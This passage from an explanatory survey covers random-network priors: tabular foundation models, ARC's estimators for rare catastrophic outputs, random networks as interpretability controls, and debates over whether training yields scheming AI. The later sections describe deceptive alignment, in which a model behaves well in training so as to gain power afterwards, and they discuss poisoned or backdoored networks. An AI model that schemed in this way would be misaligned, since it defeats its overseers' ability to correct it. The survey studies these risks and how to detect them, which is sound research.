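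Clustering has no labels, so the definition of a cluster has to come from the prior. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated some of the training data for *TabClustPFN* by drawing Gaussian clusters and bending them with random invertible networks. The trained model did better than earlier clustering methods on 44 real tables.

### Standings in November 2026

PFNs and related models now lead the TabArena benchmark, ahead of tuned tree ensembles. TabArena rates models on the Elo scale, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives the official ratings for 16 November 2026, when there were 109 entries. LimiX-2-1016 had about 1,998 points, Kumo-Tabular had 1,971, and Neuralk-AI's own model, Seldon, was fourth with 1,904. On the classification tasks alone, LimiX-2-1016 was first, Kumo-Tabular second and Seldon third. Seldon's 95% interval overlaps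 those of all three entries above it in the overall ranking, so the order at the top is uncertain.

Seldon trained only on artificial tables from random causal models, so this kind of data is enough to train a model that ranks near the top. Other developers use real tables as well. TabDPT trains on a collection of them, and Real-TabPFN continues TabPFN's training on real data. Real tables can contain patterns that nobody thought to simulate, but far fewer real tables are available, and developers must keep them separate from the test data.

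A tabular foundation model that ranks high on a general benchmark won't necessarily outperform older methods in every field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that the two do equally well on clinical data.

### Errors in the approximation and gaps in the prior

The loss is the transformer's error averaged over data sets drawn from the prior. A type of data set that makes up one in a million draws contributes almost nothing to this average, so the transformer can be far from the exact Bayesian answer on such data without noticeably raising its loss. If a real table is unlike anything in the prior, exact inference might predict badly, and the transformer might also approximate exact inference badly.

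TabPFN's predictions also depart from exact inference in small ways. The order of a table's columns can change the transformer's output, though it should not, so the second version averages several passes with the columns shuffled. By default, it also sharpens its class probabilities with a temperature of 0.9. An exact predictive distribution would not need this correction if the prior were right.

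The first TabPFN shows how an omission from the prior can affect predictions. Its artificial tables did not include many irrelevant columns, and its accuracy fell when the researchers added such columns to real data. On its worst data set, it scored about 0.98 while most other methods scored close to 1, and keeping only the five most important columns closed the gap. The second version was trained on tables with irrelevant columns and handles them well, although its architecture also changed.

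Parity is still difficult for many models. Neuralk-AI tested several on a table of 2,000 rows whose label was the parity of eight binary columns, with 5% of the labels flipped. The eight columns have 256 possible combinations, so each appears about six times among the 1,600 labelled rows. Seldon reached the best possible accuracy, 95.4%, while Kumo-Tabular scored 67.4%. The two models have similar architectures and sizes, so their training data may explain the difference, but the test did not isolate the cause.

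### Random networks as a description of real tables

A broad prior can predict well even if most of the data it generates looks nothing like real data. Suppose only 1% of the prior consists of generators suited to a particular table. The whole prior then assigns the table's labels at least 1% of the probability that the suitable part assigns them. An exact Bayesian who predicts the labels one at a time therefore has a total log loss at most ln 100, or about 4.6, higher than if they had used only the suitable part. Over 1,000 rows, this averages less than 0.005 per row.

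TabPFN's accuracy is therefore good evidence that its prior includes generators that produce data resembling many real tables, but not that typical draws from the prior resemble those tables. It also does not show that real tables come from anything like a random network, because a tree, a formula and a network can give nearly the same predictions on the same table.

Comparing priors gives more specific evidence about random networks. Müller and colleagues got good results on small tables with a prior that contained little besides random networks, and adding causal structure, trees or mixtures of functions improved results further. So random networks seem to capture some regularities in real tables but miss others, including sharp thresholds and correlated columns.

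This work does not test whether ordinary training follows the prior, because random networks only supply the training data for a PFN. Gradient descent on millions of data sets then produces the transformer that makes the predictions.

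## Predicting and interpreting the behaviour of individual untrained networks

The results so far describe random networks as a population. For example, the NNGP kernel gives the variance of the output at a fixed input across draws of the weights. One can also study how a single network, with its weights fixed, behaves across inputs. Physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and an average taken with the weights fixed "quenched".

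In a wide ReLU network with four hidden layers, σw² = 2 and no biases, the output for any fixed input averages 0 over all draws of the weights. If the weights are fixed instead, and the input components are independent standard Gaussians, the average output over all inputs is usually not 0. Random inputs with many components are nearly orthogonal, and the earlier correlation formula gives their outputs a correlation of 0.68 after four hidden layers. About 68% of the output's mean square therefore comes from a constant that differs between networks. The mean square here is 2, so a network's mean output is typically about 1.17 in size, and its outputs vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.80. The prior gives these typical sizes, but finding a particular network's mean requires its weights.

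### Estimating a mean without running the network

The obvious method is to average the network's outputs over many random inputs. With N inputs, the typical error in this example is 0.80/√N, so 10,000 inputs give an error of about 0.008. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many inputs.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the mean output from the weights without running the network. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies theoretical approaches to AI safety. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the units in each layer in turn.

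Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulant is the mean, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For variables with mean zero, the third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is E[XYZ], and the fourth-order cumulant of X is

E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]²

Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis. All cumulants above second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The 1/n expansion uses similar corrections for randomness in the weights, whereas here the weights are fixed and only the inputs are random.

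### Through a weight matrix and an activation

Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the cumulants in a simple way. If a layer's outputs have means μ, covariance matrix Σ and third cumulants κᵢⱼₖ, then the pre-activations in the next layer have

means = Wμ

covariance matrix = WΣWᵀ

third cumulants = Σᵢⱼₖ Wₐᵢ W_bj W_ck κᵢⱼₖ

These formulas are exact. The nonlinear function φ requires an approximation, because the mean of its output depends on the whole distribution of the pre-activation r. If r is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, a ReLU's mean output is

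μ Φ(μ/s) + s exp(−μ²/2s²)/√(2π)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. With s = 1, the result is 0.40 for μ = 0 and 0.70 for μ = 0.5. Higher cumulants of r add corrections to this value.

For the covariance between two different units, Wu and colleagues expand φ in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to averages over Gaussians. If the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with covariance Σᵢⱼ, the expansion gives

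Cov(φ(rᵢ), φ(rⱼ)) = aᵢaⱼΣᵢⱼ + ½bᵢbⱼΣᵢⱼ² + …

Here aᵢ is the average slope of φ at unit i and bᵢ is its average curvature. For a ReLU, aᵢ is the probability that the unit is active and bᵢ is the probability density of rᵢ at 0, where the ReLU has its kink. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, so each term is much smaller than the one before.

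Suppose two pre-activations have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. The first term gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 for the covariance of the ReLU outputs, which is 3% below the exact value of 0.0258. The same term gives 0.25 for the variance of one unit's output, which is 27% below the exact value of 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, and similarly treat higher cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one for odd orders, the error stopped shrinking as the network widened.

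### Storing fewer numbers

A ReLU's output is skewed even if its input is Gaussian, so every hidden layer creates new third cumulants. In a layer of 1,024 units, the full table of them has more than a billion entries. But to leading order, the entries for three different units i, j and k that a layer creates from nearly Gaussian inputs are

κᵢⱼₖ ≈ aᵢbⱼaₖ ΣᵢⱼΣⱼₖ + the same product with i or k in the middle

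The billion entries therefore depend on a covariance matrix with about a million entries and two short lists. The factorised version of cumulant propagation stores matrices like this one and multiplies them by the next layer's weights, without building the full table. For third cumulants, this reduces the work from about n⁴ steps to about n³ and leaves the answer unchanged. The method has to carry forward the contributions of all earlier layers, so for a deep network the work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

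### Comparison with sampling

If the method keeps cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. With K = 2, it takes about n³ steps to reach an error of order 1/n². Sampling needs about n² runs of about n² steps each to reach the same error, or n⁴ steps in total, so cumulant propagation is faster by a factor of about n. Wu and colleagues proved that the factorised version keeps at least this advantage, up to constant factors, when the required error is smaller. The proof assumes a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mainly used ReLUs.

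At width 256, they compared the estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. The best versions did better than sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With four layers, the best versions sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about ten.

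The advantage disappears in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth from four layers to eight would then multiply the error by eight at third order and by sixteen at fourth order, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, adding higher cumulants can make the estimate worse.

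These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, not running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that cumulant propagation often takes more wall-clock time than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware.

### Events too rare to sample

Wu and colleagues also replaced the final ReLU with a function that equals 1 if its pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling 5,695 inputs, which took a similar amount of arithmetic.

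If the true probability is one in a million, there is a 99.4% chance that none of the 5,695 inputs exceeds the threshold and the estimate is zero. If one does, the estimate is about 176 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, and did better than every alternative tested down to about two in 100 million.

It can do this because it calculates the tail of the distribution from the network's own mean, variance and higher cumulants. If the pre-activation were exactly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.8, its probability of exceeding 3 would be about 9 in 100,000 for a mean of 0, but only 3 in 10 million for a mean of −1. An average over all random networks would not show this 300-fold difference.

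### Why safety researchers want such estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to find dangerous behaviour that testing would miss. Wu and colleagues give the example of an event that is very rare during training but would do great harm. Ordinary training may never sample the event, so the model never learns to avoid it. Wu and colleagues' estimates of the event's probability are differentiable, so one could adjust the weights to reduce the estimated probability. ARC hopes this would also prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well on every training input but would behave badly on others.

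*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the steps ARC hopes to follow. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to improve an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

The experiments are far from this goal. Their inputs are Gaussian, and their rare event is a single number crossing a threshold. For a language model, researchers have only samples of text and no formula for their distribution, and a catastrophe is much harder to define. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 using only their estimates. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

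Trained networks are harder to handle, because training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose two units A and B are independent and each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and a third unit computes their product. Every pair of units is uncorrelated, so an estimate from means and covariances alone gives a probability of 1/8 that all three equal 1, when the true probability is 1/4. Wide random networks rarely contain such exact relationships, but a trained network may depend on them.

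ARC's proposed remedy is to give the estimator "advice" about which higher-order relationships to track, and to update this advice at every training step. Random networks would then be the base case of something like a proof by induction, but nobody has yet shown how to carry out the inductive step. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) provides a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. The largest that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had failed to fully understand one with 432.

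This programme is based on ARC's conjecture that, for any computation with a random input, some estimator that works from the computation's structure does at least as well as sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports a counterexample to a stronger version. The squared error of sampling falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and these terms add up to infinity. The stronger conjecture held that a structural estimator could always make this sum finite, which would require it to be slightly better than sampling. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean.

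Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle, which it does not contradict. But the stronger conjecture would have avoided the need to define "mechanistic", their word for estimators that derive their estimates from structure. That word still has only an informal definition, which makes the principle hard to prove or refute.

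### A contest between calculation and sampling

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, though it expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd scored each entry by its mean squared error on the last layer, with a bonus for using less arithmetic than allowed.

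Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the arithmetic budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. Variants of sampling did best. The output of a bias-free ReLU network scales with the length of its input, so entrants only needed to sample directions. Many teams used sets of directions that cover the sphere unusually evenly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one such set had less than half the mean squared error of ordinary random inputs. It also describes an improved cumulant method that cut the error of the third-order version by 77% but still had about eight times the error of structured sampling.

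AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the third-order error is proportional to (L/n)³, this change alone reduces it by a factor of about 500. The budget was again equivalent to about 65,000 runs.

By September, cumulant methods led sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, according to *Everything we tried* by the participant 504aldo. 504aldo's entry, which was around tenth on the public leaderboard, used the factorised third-order method with an approximation to the fourth cumulants that needed little compute. Its mean squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for a baseline that used only means and covariances. The non-Gaussian contributions of early layers still mattered at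 the end of the network, and leaving out even one layer's contribution made the error about four times larger.

The September leaderboard was provisional, because the final ranking depends on a new set of networks. The contrast between the two phases still supports the theory's prediction that the ratio of depth to width determines how well cumulant propagation works. It also shows that a method can be excellent for one shape of random network and poor for another.

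### The no-coincidence conjecture

An estimate from low-order cumulants assumes that everything it leaves out has little combined effect. But if a network does something that should almost never happen by chance, one would expect a reason. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes this expectation precise.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) describes the original version of the conjecture, which concerns random reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits. Here n counts bits instead of hidden units. The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so about 2ⁿ of them are expected to do so. If the outputs were independent, the chance that none would is about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly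 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

The conjecture states that there is a fast procedure for checking explanations, where "fast" means that its running time grows only polynomially with n. The procedure receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, and it satisfies two conditions:

- If a circuit has the rare property, some explanation makes the procedure accept it.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

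Trying every input would settle the matter but would take far too long, since there are about 10³⁰ inputs when n = 50. The conjecture does not require a full proof that the property holds, since the procedure may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. The conjecture also claims only that an explanation exists, not that there is a practical way to find it.

Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson would expect to find some inside AI models. Both inferences need a further argument that connects random circuits to trained networks.

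### Random networks with nearly independent outputs

A version of the conjecture for neural networks requires random networks whose outputs at different inputs are nearly independent, so that one can calculate how rare a property is. Deep ReLU networks are unsuitable because their outputs at different inputs become more alike with depth.

Dunbar and Aaronson proved which activation functions avoid this. They set the biases to zero, scale the inputs to equal length and choose the weight variance so that the signal's size stays constant, as in critical initialisation. If two pre-activations have correlation c in one layer, their correlation in the next is

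p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + …

The coefficients come from the Hermite expansion of φ. None is negative, and they add up to 1. The constant term is

p₀ = E[φ(z)]² / E[φ(z)²]

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. If φ has a nonzero mean, p₀ is positive and even uncorrelated inputs become correlated. For a ReLU, p₀ is 1/π, the value of 0.318 found earlier for orthogonal inputs. If the mean is zero and φ is nonlinear, uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, and other correlations shrink towards zero with depth. The exceptions are inputs that are multiples of each other.

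Tanh has mean zero because its positive and negative values cancel. A ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and subtracting this number from its output is enough to change how it behaves in deep networks. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5:

| Hidden layers | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
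| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Zero correlation implies independence only if the outputs are jointly Gaussian, so the network must also be wide. For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with depth to make the remaining non-Gaussian effects as small as the correlations. The derivation also assumes that corrections of order 1/n² stay small.

The rare property Dunbar and Aaronson propose is that no input in a chosen set gives an output whose components are all negative. With 20 independent output components, each input has about a one in a million chance of giving such an output. A billion independent inputs would be expected to give about a thousand of them, so finding none would call for an explanation. In an extremely deep ordinary ReLU network, all inputs of equal length give almost the same output, so either nearly all of them give an all-negative output or nearly none do.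 Finding none would then be the usual result and need no special explanation.

Zero-mean networks are therefore a sensible candidate for the conjecture, but the near-independence of their outputs is not evidence that it is true. The theorem also applies only to a fixed set of inputs as the network grows. A set that grows exponentially with network size would need stronger bounds, because small dependencies between many pairs of inputs could add up.

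### Random networks as controls

Researchers who interpret trained networks use untrained ones as a control. If a method gives the same result on an untrained network, training can't be the cause.

The best-known example concerns saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Simple gradient maps changed, but maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. Those methods still produced convincing outlines of objects because they acted partly like edge detectors. A map that looks the same after the learned weights are replaced can't explain what the network learned.

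A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal signals as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature from the text that activates it, then score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues found that labels for features from random transformers often scored about as well as labels for features from trained ones.

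Random layers preserve much of the structure of their inputs. Every occurrence of the word "Paris" enters a transformer as the same vector, even if that vector is random, and skip connections carry it through the layers. A feature that responds to "Paris" can therefore exist without any training. Random ReLU layers also preserve which pairs of inputs are more similar than others, because the more correlated two inputs are before a layer, the more correlated they are after it.

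The control shows that a high interpretability score does not establish that a feature was learned. It does not show that trained networks lack learned features, or that the autoencoder failed to find them. Two sets of features can have the same average score even if one responds to single words and the other to abstract ideas. One can tell them apart by changing a feature and observing the effect. If a trained model uses its "Paris" feature to represent the city, strengthening that feature should make words related to France more likely. In a random transformer, strengthening such a feature would change the output arbitrarily.

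A feature found in a random network can still contain useful information about the data, so its presence there does not make it an artefact. NNGP predictions rely on random features and were fairly accurate on CIFAR-10. The information in these features comes from the inputs and the architecture.

The result of a control also depends on the kind of random network. An ordinary deep ReLU network makes different inputs look alike, while one with shifted ReLUs makes them look unrelated, so the same interpretability method could find clear features in one and almost none in the other. A fair control should have the trained network's architecture and similar signal sizes in each layer. Passing the test is still only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change when the weights change and still be wrong.

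## Arguments from the prior about whether training produces scheming AI

Scheming, also called deceptive alignment, means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word for an AI that understands its training process and scores well so that it, or other AIs, can gain power afterwards. A schemer and an honest model can give the same outputs on every training input, in which case a Bayesian could distinguish them only by their prior probabilities. Some alignment researchers therefore ask which kind of model has the higher prior probability.

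Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model trained with standard methods will be a schemer, if it is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at 0.1% or less. Much of the disagreement is about the counting argument.

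### The counting argument

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers models that perform perfectly in training because they fully understand what their trainers want. He compares them to three people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he has the same values as God, and Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Pascal, who represents the schemer, follows it because he expects punishment otherwise. There is only one way to be Christ, but there are several ways to be Luther, since the Bible has equivalent copies and readings. There are a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about the long term.

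Carlsmith sets out the argument in steps, using the example of an AI that is rewarded for collecting gold coins:

1. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It must want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or spreading happiness, because any of these gives it a reason to score well for now.
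3. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming is a good strategy. Carlsmith is unsure whether it is, because training might change the model's goals anyway, or the model might never gain enough power to make the effort worthwhile.

Hubinger also gives a version based on description length. It assumes that every model consists of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All capable models need much the same knowledge and planning, so they differ mainly in the goal. An honest model has to encode what its trainers want, which may be complicated, whereas a schemer can encode the simplest possible long-term goal and use its knowledge of the world to work out what its trainers want. A prior that favours short descriptions would favour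 the schemer, while one that favours fast computation would favour the honest model, because the schemer has to do extra reasoning. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed, since the smallest networks that can fit the data tend to generalise badly.

Hubinger cites research on network priors as evidence that such a comparison is relevant to training. Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches functions at roughly the rates expected from random sampling. If this also holds for advanced models, the outcome depends mostly on the prior and little on the path that training takes. Hubinger separately considers the case where the path does matter, and again concludes that scheming is the likely result.

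### What a count leaves out

For any class of models that fit the training data,

prior probability of the class = number of models × average prior probability of each

Suppose there are a million possible schemers, each with prior probability 10⁻¹², and one honest model with prior probability 10⁻⁵. The schemers have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, so the honest model is ten times as likely as all of them together. The move from step 3 to step 4 leaves out the second factor.

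Carlsmith raises this problem himself. He notes that the set of possible goals seems to be infinite, so comparing parts of it requires a measure, which assigns each part a size, rather than a count. He calls the inference from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because training may favour one class of model as a whole. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob ate Chinese food, since he may prefer Mexican.

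Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

Training might easily overcome even a huge numerical advantage for schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and a large training run may have a million steps.

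Carlsmith also estimates how much a schemer gains from having a simpler goal. If a model already represents 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any one of them, so Carlsmith reasons that a simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, freeing 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model would hardly affect performance.

If each extra bit halved a model's prior probability, the same 50 bits would make a model with the simpler goal 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as probable. It therefore matters whether training favours simple functions directly or whether simplicity helps only by freeing parameters to earn more reward. As possible evidence that training favours them directly, Carlsmith cites work by Mingard suggesting that simpler functions are more probable at initialisation, though he says he has not investigated this in any depth.

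### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument would also imply that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by the counting argument, training should produce one that overfits.

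They apply this to networks that learn to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit the data after 992 training examples. A function chosen uniformly from these would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why ordinary training avoids these functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. These networks labelled the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing scores 50% and ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5%. The poisoned networks' weights were often close to those of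 networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how one describes the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a point uniformly along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle. Random initialisation doesn't have this ambiguity, because the programmer specifies the distribution of the weights.

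### Counting parameter settings instead

Hubinger replies that the overfitting argument should count programs instead of functions. Suppose the data points lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while many functions memorise the points and do something else elsewhere. But a vast number of programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that has no effect. A program that memorises every point leaves less room, so programs that compute the line outnumber those that memorise the points.

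Neural networks have similar free space. In Madhow and Wang's construction, for example, most of the large network's weights can take any value. Counting parameter settings can therefore predict good generalisation and still, in principle, favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent for this reason. The text "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if random bits fill the space after it, the shorter text covers a great many goals.

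This reply keeps the form of the argument but leaves its conclusion unsupported. An honest model also corresponds to a vast number of parameter settings, so having more possible goals no longer shows that schemers correspond to more settings. Belrose answered that the claim that they do is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do the count effectively.

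Belrose suggested using the NNGP because researchers can calculate with this prior. Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that the low-level properties of such a prior are hard to connect to something like deception.

### How far the results on priors reach

Experiments on the prior rule out any argument, whether about overfitting or scheming, that depends on all functions being equally likely. In the Boolean experiments, networks with a strong simplicity bias generalised well on simple targets, whereas a function chosen uniformly at random from those that fit the training data would almost never do so.

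The experiments do not show whether schemers have more prior probability than honest models. They record only a network's outputs on a small, fixed set of inputs, which do not reveal its goals. If someone listed the situations in which a schemer would turn against its trainers, the NNGP could in principle give the probability of harmful outputs in those situations, given good outputs in training. But nobody has such a list, and a model might also produce harmful outputs by mistake. The Gaussian approximation is also least reliable for very rare functions, and random networks that can make long-term plans must be extraordinarily rare.

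Hubinger's argument also needs a particular kind of simplicity, a prior that favours short descriptions of goals. The experiments found a bias towards regular tables of outputs, and random networks rarely compute parity even though its rule is short. Belrose and Pope argue that a different bias, towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, counts against scheming, because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But useful language models also have to respond to small cues, since a single "not" can reverse an instruction. Results from small supervised tasks don't establish either inference.

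Hubinger is most worried about scheming that arises after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Later training starts from the pretrained network instead of from random weights. Even if this training samples faithfully from a prior, that prior is a distribution over pretrained networks, which may favour very different behaviour from the initialisation distribution.

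### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Researchers can at least try to measure how much of the prior a trained network's behaviour occupies. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that a random initialisation would land in a region around the trained weights where networks behave almost identically. They measure the difference in behaviour by the average KL divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of the other network, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats. The region contains every point reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without exceeding this limit.

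The method picks a random direction u and searches for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the limit. It usually repeats this for 100 to 3,000 directions. For a network with N parameters and a uniform prior, the volume of the region is

volume = (volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1) × average of r(u)ᴺ

For a Gaussian prior, the method instead adds up the probability along each direction, out to the distance r(u).

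The formula is correct on average, but almost every estimate is far too low. For example, a region in 1,000 dimensions might be shaped like a stretched ball, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. In a typical random direction, the boundary is about 1.41 away, but a round ball with the same volume would have a radius of 3.16. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of the radius, so the typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵². Rare directions that lie mostly along the long axes would make up the difference, but a practical sample almost never includes them.

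The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of at least 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so Scherlis and Belrose treat their estimate as a lower bound. They improve it by sampling more often in directions where behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores help to identify these directions. This raised the estimates substantially, but it is still unclear how close they are to the true volume.

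They tested a network with 4,810 parameters on handwritten digits, a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and a small language model, Pythia 31M. For the trained Pythia model, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or roughly twelve zeros per parameter. The probability fell rapidly early in training and then more smoothly. Less probable behaviour takes more bits to specify, so the fall suggests that the model's behaviour became more complex as it learned.

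Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a poisoned one. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger estimated volume, apparently because the extra loss term slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below that of the ordinary network. The final difference appeared even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, on which the two networks performed alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming or hidden backdoors.

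A small volume in parameter space can be a warning sign of scheming only if schemers occupy less volume than honest models. Poisoned networks did occupy less volume than unpoisoned ones, but if Hubinger's simplicity argument is right, a schemer would occupy more than an honest model.

The volumes also supply only part of what a prediction about training needs. For two groups of networks, A and B, that fit the data,

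P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (prior probability of A / prior probability of B) × (pull of A / pull of B)

Here "pull" means how much more likely training is than a random draw to land in the group. The estimator measures the prior probability of one region, whereas the counting argument concerns the total prior probability of all schemers. The estimator also does not measure pull. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior, but they consider their results broadly consistent with weaker forms of the volume hypothesis, in which differences in volume matter more than differences in pull.

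### Whether a goal is a separate part of the network

The best case for expecting schemers starts from a model that can plan, has long-term goals and understands its training. Nearly any long-term goal gives such a model a reason to behave well, so the training data can't select the intended one. Most of the probability then goes to other goals, unless the prior specifically favours what the trainers want. This argument doesn't require all goals to be equally likely, and in the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter argued that it holds for almost any measure one could choose. The post's author replied that a selection process can make a rare property common, since most genomes for animals as intelligent as a mouse would not produce legs, yet evolution can reliably produce animals that have them.

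The best argument against expecting training to produce scheming AI relies on how networks generalise in practice. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level during training. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct this, although many stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes objects that such an agent is far too limited to scheme, so its training is little evidence about models that can.

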